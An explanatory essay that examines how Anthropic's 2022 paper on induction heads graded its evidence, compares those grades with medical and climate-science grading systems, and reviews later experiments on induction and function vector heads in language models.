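# Grading the evidence for each claim: the tables in Anthropic's 2022 induction heads paper

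## What did the 2022 paper claim, and how did it grade its evidence?

Induction heads are small components of language models that continue a pattern when it starts to repeat. Researchers at Anthropic described them in December 2021. Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) went further in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposing that these heads might account for most of what large language models gain from earlier text when predicting later text. They could not prove this, but they had good evidence for very small models and weaker evidence for large ones. They included a table that graded the evidence separately for each part of the claim and each class of model.

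The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code. Anthropic was interested in it for safety reasons, because people who know how a model arrives at its output may be able to spot problems that external testing would miss.

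### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

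Modern language models are transformers, which are built mainly from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a head "attends" to the position it draws information from. MLP layers process each position separately, so they cannot move information between positions. An ordinary transformer alternates layers of attention heads with MLP layers.

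In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers, because they had had much less success understanding those layers. They called this a major weakness of their work. But the attention-only models were simple enough to analyze mathematically, and the researchers found induction heads in one with two layers.

### How an induction head works

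Both Anthropic papers use the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book as a sample text. The name Dursley splits into three tokens: "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose "Mr Dursley" has appeared near the start and the text has now reached "Mrs Durs". The obvious next token is "ley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses the same name to explain the standard account, which goes as follows.

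1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley", it writes down the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the second "urs". It compares the current token with the information that step 1 left at every earlier position, and finds a match at the first "ley".
3. The induction head attends to that "ley" and copies it to the output, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

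A model with a single layer cannot do this. Each position initially holds only its own token and its place in the order, so an earlier head has to add the information that "urs" came before "ley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. It can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

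"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses a narrow formal definition of an induction head. When the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on general knowledge of which words go together, so it has to use the repetition.

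The 2022 paper's intended claim covers much more than literal copying. It includes "fuzzy" matching, where the earlier passage only resembles the current one, as an English word resembles its French translation. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found several heads that do this in Claude Haiku 3.5, including one that matches on sound and attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". Finding such heads does not show how much of a model's use of context they explain.

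### The measure, the hypothesis and the models

Later tokens are on average easier to predict than early ones, since the model has more text to go on. This fall in loss is what Olsson and colleagues mean by in-context learning. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, so that a higher number means more use of context. (Some passages of the paper subtract the other way round, which only changes the sign.)

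A model with an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, for example, has a score of 0.4. Because loss is a logarithm, the right token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. These losses are invented, but the researchers measured a score of roughly 0.4 in all their models with more than one layer. The score rose to that level from below 0.15 in a short stretch early in training, during which induction heads also formed.

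The score doesn't measure how good a model is overall. A better model with losses of 2.4 and 2.0 would also score 0.4, and in practice a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored nearly the same. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before token 50, where the score starts. Olsson and colleagues admit that they chose positions 50 and 500 "somewhat arbitrarily", though other choices gave similar results.

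Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning instead, which is doing a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate. This measures performance on one chosen task, whereas the score averages over ordinary text, most of which contains no such exercise. Olsson and colleagues preferred the score because it did not depend on their choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it does not isolate particular behaviours. The two measures tend to go together, but a component could matter a great deal for one and little for the other, and that possibility is central to later experiments.

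Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect.

The evidence came from 34 models, each trained once, with snapshots saved during training. The small models had one to six layers and came in two versions, attention-only and with MLPs. A few others had a modified attention mechanism that lets a single layer form induction heads. The large models came from the "full-scale" series, which ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

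"Large" describes that range only loosely. The six-layer model in the full-scale series has the same width and the same number of heads per layer as the six-layer small model with MLPs. Even the largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was modest for its time. Nanda gives 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Ablating a component means removing it or replacing its output to see what the model loses. They set one head's contribution to zero at a time and measured the loss on 10,000 stretches of text, each 512 tokens long. In the version they mainly report, they kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, so removing a head changed what it passed on to the output but not where other heads attended.

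The count is so high because the researchers repeated the procedure throughout training. A six-layer model has 72 heads, so ablating each one at 200 snapshots takes 14,400 ablations for that model alone. All the ablations were on small models, and the researchers had none for the full-scale series. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

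### The summary table

Olsson and colleagues organise their case as six arguments, each with its own small table, an arrangement that the paper credits to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ahead of these stands a summary, which gives the strongest argument for each sub-claim:

| | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Induction heads contribute some of it** | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational & mechanistic |
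| **Induction heads contribute the majority of it** | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

One row covers the sub-claim that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning, and the other covers the sub-claim that they contribute the majority of it. Each cell has two labels, one for the strength of the evidence (weak, medium or strong, with no number attached) and one for its kind. "Causal" means that the researchers removed heads and watched the score change. "Correlational" means that the heads and the score appeared together, and "mechanistic" means that the conclusion follows from how the heads compute.

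"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" puts its main hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, in the bottom right cell of the table. It rates the best available argument for this hypothesis as medium in strength and based on correlation, and no other cell has weaker support.

The second label matters because two claims can have the same grade for different reasons. Two cells in the bottom row are graded "medium". For small models with MLPs, the researchers intervened and saw an effect, but it is unclear how much of the total to credit to induction heads. For large models, they saw induction heads form while the score rose, and a third factor could have caused both. Perhaps models learn at that moment to make their layers work together in general, which would give them induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. Improving the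 grade for small models would require a better way of dividing up credit. For large models, the obvious step is to run the missing ablations.

In any model, a few clear cases like the second "ley" are enough to show that induction heads contribute something. Showing that they contribute the majority is harder, because a researcher has to measure the total, work out the heads' share of it, and account for anything else that might be responsible.

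In attention-only models this is feasible, because the output is very nearly a sum: one term for each head, plus a term that depends only on the current token and so cannot make use of context. Suppose the score is 0.4 and the separate removals of the induction heads lower it by 0.3 in all. Then those heads supply about three quarters. (The figures are again invented.)

In models with MLP layers, adding up the effects of removing individual heads can understate or overstate what the heads contribute. Two heads may feed the same MLP mechanism, which still works reasonably well with only one of them. Removing each head in turn then has little effect, even though the pair contributes a lot. Removing a head may also shift the inputs of an MLP layer enough to disrupt it, which makes a head with no real role look important. This is why the grade in the bottom row drops from strong to medium in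 the middle column, while "some" stays strong there. For the large models, there were no ablations to add up.

The paper's abstract reduces the six cells to two in one sentence. It reports "strong, causal evidence" for "small attention-only models" and correlational evidence for "larger models with MLPs". Anyone who knows the paper from its abstract will remember a contrast between small models and large ones.

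The abstract's sentence omits the table's middle column, which covers small models with MLPs. Readers who assume the second half of the sentence includes these models will think the evidence for them is only correlational, though the table lists it as causal in both rows. The sentence also doesn't distinguish between "some" and "majority", so it leaves out the mechanistic evidence for the weaker sub-claim in large models. Its second half gives the kind of evidence but not the strength, omitting the "medium" grade for large models. An abstract has to be short, and this one does say elsewhere that the evidence is preliminary and indirect, but the sentence still undersells the results for small models with MLPs.

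Models with many layers and MLPs were too complicated for Olsson and colleagues to take apart directly, so indirect evidence was the best available. They compare their position to that of a neuroscientist who cannot trace every connection in a brain and instead learns from its development, injuries and deliberate disturbances. They reported their case despite its gaps because later work could build on the results and establish the claim more firmly. They also expected evidence of this sort to become common as interpretability advanced, and wanted "a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive".

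That is a norm about publishing inconclusive evidence, and it does not require other researchers to print tables. The summary table's stated purpose is simply to show where the paper's evidence is more or less conclusive.

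## How were the grades reached, and are they consistent?

Each of the six arguments has a table with the same six cells as the summary, which makes 36 cells in total. Olsson and colleagues filled in 24 and left 12 blank. The table below condenses all 36. In each pair, the first grade is for "some" and the second for "majority". A dash marks a blank cell, and "unrated" marks a cell that has a kind of evidence but no strength.

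| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Co-occurrence in training** | Correlational | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
| **2. Changed architecture** | Interventional | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| **3. Ablation** | Causal | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
| **4. Examples of abstract behaviour** | Plausibility | – / – | – / – | unrated / unrated |
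| **5. Reverse engineering** | Mechanistic | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
| **6. Extrapolation from small models** | Analogy | – / – | – / – | unrated / unrated |

### The experiments behind the grades

The co-occurrence argument rests on the early jump in the score, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, as induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues place the jump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and more than three quarters of the final score appears in that window. Scores stay low in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. The pattern also held when the researchers trained some small models only on internet books. They saw no link between the jump and scheduled changes in the training settings. However, their model details put the jump in small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with a gradual increase in the learning rate over the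 first 1.5 billion.

Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence "medium" in every cell. It is what one would expect if induction heads produced most in-context learning, but some other change could have caused both to increase. The evidence is weaker for the large models because they have fewer snapshots. The researchers saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, which gives around 50 snapshots in a window of 2.5 billion tokens. They saved the full-scale models at doubling intervals, which gives only 14 or 15 snapshots each. In the four smaller full-scale models, the snapshots nearest the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside it. Olsson and colleagues concede that co-occurrence across 15 points is "less surprising and weaker evidence", yet they give the large models the same grade as the small ones.

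Olsson and colleagues also consider their case more solid for the moment of the jump than for the finished model, a difference the tables don't show. Their reason is that after the jump the score stays flat while the model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so maintaining the gap it measures probably gets harder. New mechanisms may be producing part of that gap.

For the second argument, they changed the architecture to see whether the jump would move. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position. In the altered "smeared key" models, each key is a blend of a position's own key and the key of the position before it:

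new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns during training, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head works as usual. When it is close to 0, the first "ley" in the Dursley example has roughly the key for "urs", so a head at the second "urs" can find it without relying on an earlier layer.

If induction heads are the main cause of the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model did show the jump, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than its unmodified counterpart. The grades are medium for small models and weak for large ones because smearing the keys makes a bigger difference to small models.

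Olsson and colleagues call the ablations "by far our strongest evidence" for the models they cover. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score, probably because the damaged model gets worse at predictions it used to make without the earlier text, which leaves more for in-context learning to improve.

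Both sub-claims get a "strong" in those models. For small models with MLPs, the grade for "majority" drops to medium because it is difficult to divide up credit. The researchers also list two unexplained results in these models. The effects of ablation were much less sharply peaked in the four-layer model with MLPs than in any other model, and removing one particular induction head from the six-layer one moved the score in the wrong direction.

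The fourth argument consists of examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. Three of its heads pass the formal test for induction heads, and two also do something more abstract. One helps to translate between English, French and German. The other sorts lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with about a quarter if attention were spread evenly over the lines.

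The translation head is a less clear case. It attends to the right places, but its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation. A few examples can show what induction heads are capable of, but not how much of the in-context learning score they explain. Olsson and colleagues label this evidence "plausibility" without grading its strength.

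Reverse engineering supports "some" directly, through reasoning about how the heads work. A head that looks up what followed similar passages has more passages to draw on as the text gets longer, so it should help later predictions more than early ones. For "majority", the only grade is a weak one for attention-only models, based on elimination. In the two-layer model that Anthropic had already reverse-engineered, the only other candidates were simpler copying heads, and one-layer models have those too but show little in-context learning.

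Even in such small models, the simple account of an induction head is incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described replacing the attention patterns of induction heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. A simple version of the rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

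The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both show the jump, by about the same amount, and both form induction heads during it, so the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism operates in both. The argument's label is "analogy", again with no strength rating. Olsson and colleagues give a good reason for caution: larger models have more heads, so they have room for other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers. If these form in the same window, they could together matter more than induction heads in models above some size.

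### How six tables became one

According to its caption, the summary table gives the strongest argument for each sub-claim, but in the text it is "the sum of the evidence from all six lines of reasoning". These are different rules. The cell for the paper's main hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, shows which rule the researchers followed.

1. Co-occurrence offers that cell medium, correlational evidence.
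2. The changed architecture offers weak, interventional evidence.
3. Ablation offers nothing, because there were no ablations on large models.
4. The examples offer plausibility.
5. Reverse engineering leaves the cell blank.
6. Extrapolation offers an analogy.

The summary has "Medium, Correlational", which is the co-occurrence grade unchanged. If this is a sum, the other three entries added nothing to it.

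The strongest-argument rule gives the right strength in all six summary cells, but it doesn't determine which kind of evidence to list in the four cells with ties. For "some" in large models, correlational and mechanistic evidence tie at medium, and the summary lists both. For "some" in each class of small model, causal and mechanistic evidence tie at strong, but the summary lists only "causal". For "majority" in small models with MLPs, three kinds tie at medium, but the summary lists only "causal".

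Read charitably, the table may list only the causal evidence when it ties in strength with another kind, and every tied kind when there is no causal evidence. This rule reproduces all six cells and fits the remark that ablations are the strongest evidence, but the paper never states it.

Taking only the strongest argument also hides how much support each grade has. The "majority" cell for small models with MLPs has three medium arguments behind it, so it would stay at medium if any one of them failed. The same cell for large models has only one, the co-occurrence argument, and would drop to weak without it. Most of the large models had only a single snapshot in the critical window for that argument.

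In all seven tables, the grade for the claim that induction heads contribute "some" of in-context learning is at least as high as the grade for "the majority". The grades are consistent in this respect, because anything that contributes the majority also contributes some.

### Undefined labels and blank cells

Olsson and colleagues do not define the three strengths or the six kinds of evidence in the main text, footnotes or appendix. The appendix does describe other details precisely, such as the test for whether a head attends to the right place, which uses 25 random tokens repeated four times, with scores averaged over ten examples.

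"Interventional" and "causal" are especially hard to tell apart, since intervening is the usual way to establish a cause. Presumably "causal" refers to removing particular heads from a trained model, and "interventional" to changing the architecture, which affects the whole course of training. "Plausibility" and "analogy" each seem to name both a kind of evidence and a grade. They look weaker than "weak", but nothing in the paper confirms that.

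Blank cells can mean different things too. In the ablation table, they mean the researchers did not run the experiment. In the reverse-engineering table, they mean the argument has no bearing on what fraction the heads contribute. The extrapolation table has blanks for small models because the extrapolation starts from those models. A careful reader can work this out from the text, but someone who looks only at the tables could mistake "not tested" for "no evidence found".

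Olsson and colleagues don't treat all missing experiments the same way, either. They present no ablations of large models and no large smeared-key models, only ones with one and two layers. Yet for large models they grade the smeared-key evidence "weak" and leave the ablation entry blank. They may have tested deeper smeared-key models, since they mention an effect in "two-layer and larger models". If they didn't, the "weak" rests on extrapolation from small models, which the sixth argument already covers.

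### Where the grades and the prose disagree

The most puzzling grade is in the reverse-engineering table, which lists "Strong, Mechanistic" evidence for the sub-claim that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning in small models with MLPs. But the researchers acknowledge that they could not yet do this kind of analysis on any model with MLP layers.

The argument has two versions. One derives a head's behaviour from the model's weights, which the researchers could do only in attention-only models. The other is that a head with the observed behaviour must help. This second version needs no reverse engineering, so it could justify a "strong" for small models with MLPs, but it applies equally to large models, where the grade is only medium. Olsson and colleagues call it "a very strong argument" for a contribution "both in large and small models". At least one of the two grades looks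 wrong on either version.

According to the appendix, heads' scores on the tests separate less sharply in large models, so induction heads are less distinct there. This might justify a lower grade, but the researchers don't give it as their reason.

A milder mismatch is that the text introducing the summary table describes "a strong case" that induction heads play some role in all models, but the grade for large models is "Medium". This is easier to explain, because there is no contradiction if the grade is for the best single argument and the "strong case" is the combined weight of several. Correlational and mechanistic evidence have different weaknesses, so together they could reasonably make a stronger case than either alone. This explanation works only if the caption is right and the description of the table as a sum is wrong.

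The word "medium" also covers a wide range. The table has "Medium, Causal" for the "majority" claim in small models with MLPs, but in the text the researchers call the same evidence "only suggestive". They use the same phrase for the fourth argument's examples, which have no strength grade. The researchers didn't say that "medium" means "more likely than not", though readers might take it that way.

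### How medicine and climate science define their grades

Medicine has a widely used system for grading evidence called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, lists its four levels as high, moderate, low and very low. *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2*, a Japanese guideline that uses such a scale, defines "high" to mean that the authors are very sure the true effect is close to the estimate, and "low" to mean that the two may be very different.

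According to SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence*, randomized trials without important limitations start as high-quality evidence, and observational studies generally start as low. Raters then adjust the level. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives five reasons to lower it: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and publication bias. It gives three reasons to raise it: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining confounding that would probably have hidden the effect.

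The raters typically write systematic reviews or sit on guideline panels, and they judge all the studies of an outcome together, whereas Olsson and colleagues graded their own experiments.

When evidence covers several outcomes, raters usually give it the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. This rule combines ratings for different claims, whereas the 2022 summary combines arguments for the same claim, so the two don't conflict. But the rule is useful for broad hypotheses, because a claim about transformers "of any size" would get the grade for large models, however good the evidence for small ones.

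GRADE was built for medical treatments and applies only loosely to neural networks, but it would probably have assigned different grades in some places where the 2022 paper gave the same one. The co-occurrence evidence is observational, so it would start at low. An abrupt jump across many models might be a reason to raise that grade. For the large models, the sparse snapshots would be a reason not to raise it, and the identical grades across the three columns would then need to be justified.

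The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) instead asks author teams to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). The teams use these two ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Confidence increases with more evidence and more agreement, but the guidance allows some flexibility in the level assigned to each combination.

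The IPCC keeps this confidence scale separate from its terms for probability, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. When a team can't assign a confidence level, it reports its ratings of evidence and agreement instead. Teams must also give a "traceable account" in the text of how they reached each judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The 2022 paper credits its arguments to conversations among four of its authors and mentions no separate ratings.

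Schünemann and colleagues say that GRADE still requires judgement and that raters will sometimes legitimately disagree. Critics of the IPCC's framework have complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear, according to *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports.

The 2022 paper nearly gives a traceable account. Next to the co-occurrence table, for example, Olsson and colleagues list reasons for and against believing that the link is causal. To match the other systems, they would need to define each strength, say what raises or lowers it, distinguish "not tested" from "not applicable", and explain how they combined the arguments. This might take half a page.

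Rating a whole set of studies together, as GRADE does, would have been much harder. Checking for inconsistent results or publication bias requires a body of published research, and Anthropic had described induction heads only three months before the paper came out.

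## Have the grades held up in later experiments?

Since 2022, researchers have removed induction heads from much larger models and trained models that form very few of them. But most of these studies measured few-shot learning, so they can't directly confirm or refute the grades, which are for a claim about the in-context learning score.

### Small attention-only models

Later in 2022, a team at Redwood Research used a method called causal scrubbing to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. Any account of how a model does a task implies that some of the model's internal computations don't matter for that task. The researchers replaced those computations with what the model computed on an unrelated text. If the account was right, the model should have predicted about as well as before.

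The team first gave the model's two induction heads only unrelated text. On examples chosen because induction tends to help with them, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is the heads' contribution, and the team scored each account by the percentage of that contribution that remained after scrubbing.

In the standard account, the head's query at the second "urs" depends only on that token, its key at the first "ley" comes only from the previous-token head, and what it copies depends only on the token "ley". On its own, the assumption about queries preserved 51% of the difference, the one about keys 79%, and the one about copying 90%. Together, the three preserved only 35%.

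The Redwood team then loosened the account, for example by letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens and by allowing for first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. One refined version preserved 86%, and a less specific one reached 91%. Some of the 2022 paper's authors, who had proposed the standard account, guessed the low first figure roughly correctly when the Redwood team asked them.

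The 2021 framework paper was the first to describe induction heads. One of its authors later also admitted that the group had misunderstood the heads in its two-layer model because of a bug in a software library the author had written. The author added that they had always expected some induction heads to match on several tokens, and that the mistake didn't reflect their general understanding of induction heads.

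All this concerns how the heads work, not how much they matter. The 35% is a share of the heads' contribution, so it only makes sense if they contribute something. The "strong, causal" grades for these models are unaffected because they came from ablation, and removing a head does the same damage whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

The mechanistic grades are more open to doubt. The bug weakens the argument that Olsson and colleagues based on the 2021 analysis. It also weakens their argument by elimination for "majority", which relied on the same two-layer model, so their "weak" grade for that argument now looks sensible.

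Redwood's first step provides separate evidence that induction heads improve a small model's predictions. It can't show whether they account for most of the in-context learning score, because the team used examples that favoured induction and didn't compare early tokens with late ones.

### Removing heads from large models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, 2023) studied OPT-66B, an open model with five times as many parameters as the largest in the 2022 paper. They estimated how much each of its 4,608 attention heads mattered for 14 language tasks, then removed the least important heads first. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Heads that did well on tests for induction tended to be among the important ones, but Bansal and colleagues explicitly did not claim a causal link, so the evidence for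 large models was still correlational.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads directly from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In each model, they took the 1% of heads that scored highest on repeated random text and replaced each head's output with its average. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

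In one task, the model had to recognize four-letter sequences that repeat, such as "Q A Q A", after seeing ten labelled examples. Removing the induction heads reduced Llama's accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random heads reduced it only to 85.9%. The larger model's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without its induction heads, and to 86.9% without random heads. The researchers also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to the tokens that induction would pick out. This reduced Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the drop seems to come from losing that attention pattern.

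Similar effects appeared in some ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the induction heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads.

The experiment that removed heads provided the kind of causal evidence that the 2022 table lacked for large models, although it was about few-shot learning. It didn't show whether those heads mattered because of induction or something else they did.

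### Function vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function vector heads. These are attention heads whose output contains a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and Egypt with Cairo, then ends with China. An induction head cannot copy "Beijing" because the word isn't in the prompt. A function vector head could pass on something like "name the capital", which later layers can use.

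To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function vector score.

A later study scored attention heads as induction heads and as function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then compared the top 2% on each measure. In seven of the models, the two groups had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was 5–15%. Even so, the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads too.

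To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads in order of induction score, but kept the top 2% of function vector heads. They then removed heads in order of function vector score and kept the top 2% of induction heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads did much more harm, and the gap widened as models got larger. Removing induction heads without sparing function vector heads did lower few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova did not take care to spare function vector heads, so their results may partly reflect the loss of those heads, though they used different models and mostly different tasks.

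Yin and Steinhardt also measured how the same ablations affected the 2022 paper's score, using 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Few-shot learning, by contrast, depended more on function vector heads. The score results support the claim that induction heads contribute some of the score in large models, but they don't show what fraction.

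The 2022 hypothesis included fuzzy induction heads, and some function vector heads might qualify, depending on how high an induction score one requires. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so about 50 of them have higher induction scores than a head at the 95th percentile. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the model's heads scored 0.3 or more, while the best reached 0.98. If function vector heads rank in Llama-3-8B as they do in most of the 12 models, few of them would be more than weak induction heads by the formal test.

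The two kinds of head may still be related. In the seven models for which Yin and Steinhardt had training snapshots, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads first had high induction scores, but the researchers never saw a function vector head turn into an induction head. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could matter a great deal for few-shot learning early in training and much less in the finished model.

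### Training models to copy less, or more

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened during training instead. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the passage. If "urs ley" had appeared earlier, for instance, they ignored the loss on "ley" when it followed "urs" again. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, so training did little to reward induction.

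The method worked. The altered model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens ended up 66% below the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the attention test for induction, compared with 12 in the normal model. A third model that ignored the same number of random tokens copied almost as well as the normal one, so the loss of training signal did not cause the drop in copying.

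Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that the model cannot solve by copying. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented that, the altered model outscored the normal one, 22.1% to 15.1%. Strong induction heads were evidently not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning, at least at this model size and these modest accuracies.

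The 2022 score, by contrast, jumped in the normal model, as before, but got worse over training in the altered one. When the researchers measured it only at tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared from the normal model too. This is good evidence that the jump mostly reflects copying. The evidence comes from an intervention in a model well within the size range of the 2022 paper's large models, for which that paper had mainly correlations.

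However, the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The altered model's loss counted only tokens for which copying an earlier continuation would have been wrong. Training therefore discouraged copying, and six of the model's ten strongest heads on the attention test made the correct token less likely. This avoidance of copying could explain part of the fall in the score.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed repeated strings of 20 random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, keeping the amount of computation fixed. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot results were no better. They report that the repeated strings reliably increased induction activity. But at a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores, against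 six in the best of the altered models. It also did better on a set of 19 simple tasks.

When Sabry and Belz removed the top induction heads from that natural-text model, its average on those tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Their ablation did not spare function vector heads, so it has the same weakness as the earlier ones. Still, the drop makes their study poor evidence for dismissing induction heads. The study does show that a model can have more induction activity without being better at few-shot learning. They did not measure the 2022 paper's score.

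### Small models with MLPs

Later experiments support the table's middle column less well. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head did not affect the score significantly more than removing random heads did. The smallest of these models, Pythia-70M, has six layers with MLPs, like the deepest of the 2022 paper's small models. If induction heads accounted for most of the score in such a model, removing the strongest ones should affect it more than removing random heads does.

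The methods differed too much for this to be a clean refutation. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and held attention patterns fixed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and let the patterns change in response. In a model with only 48 heads, removing several random ones may do enough damage to hide a real difference.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and tested the models on a synthetic copying task. Compared with the effect of removing random heads, the effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, barely significant in Pythia-410M, and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. A weak effect could mean that other heads do the same job. Because induction heads are defined by copying, even a clear effect supports only the claim that they contribute something.

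He also removed the whole MLP block in the same layer, which typically did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score changed by 2.16 when he removed the block and by 1.41 when he removed the head. But a block is much bigger than a head, and removing it may spoil information that other heads need, so these results don't show that MLPs do most of the copying. Olsson and colleagues lowered their grade for "majority" in these models because of the same difficulty in dividing credit between heads and MLPs.

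### How the claim changed in citation

Yin and Steinhardt present their results as a challenge to the view that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning. They cite the 2022 paper for that view, but its tables contain no grade for it. Olsson and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion, because they called their measure "in-context learning", wrote that it correlates on average with performance on specific tasks, and used few-shot examples in their fourth argument. Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 measure accurately, recommend calling it "token-loss difference" instead, and name the change of measure as the main reason for the conflicting results.

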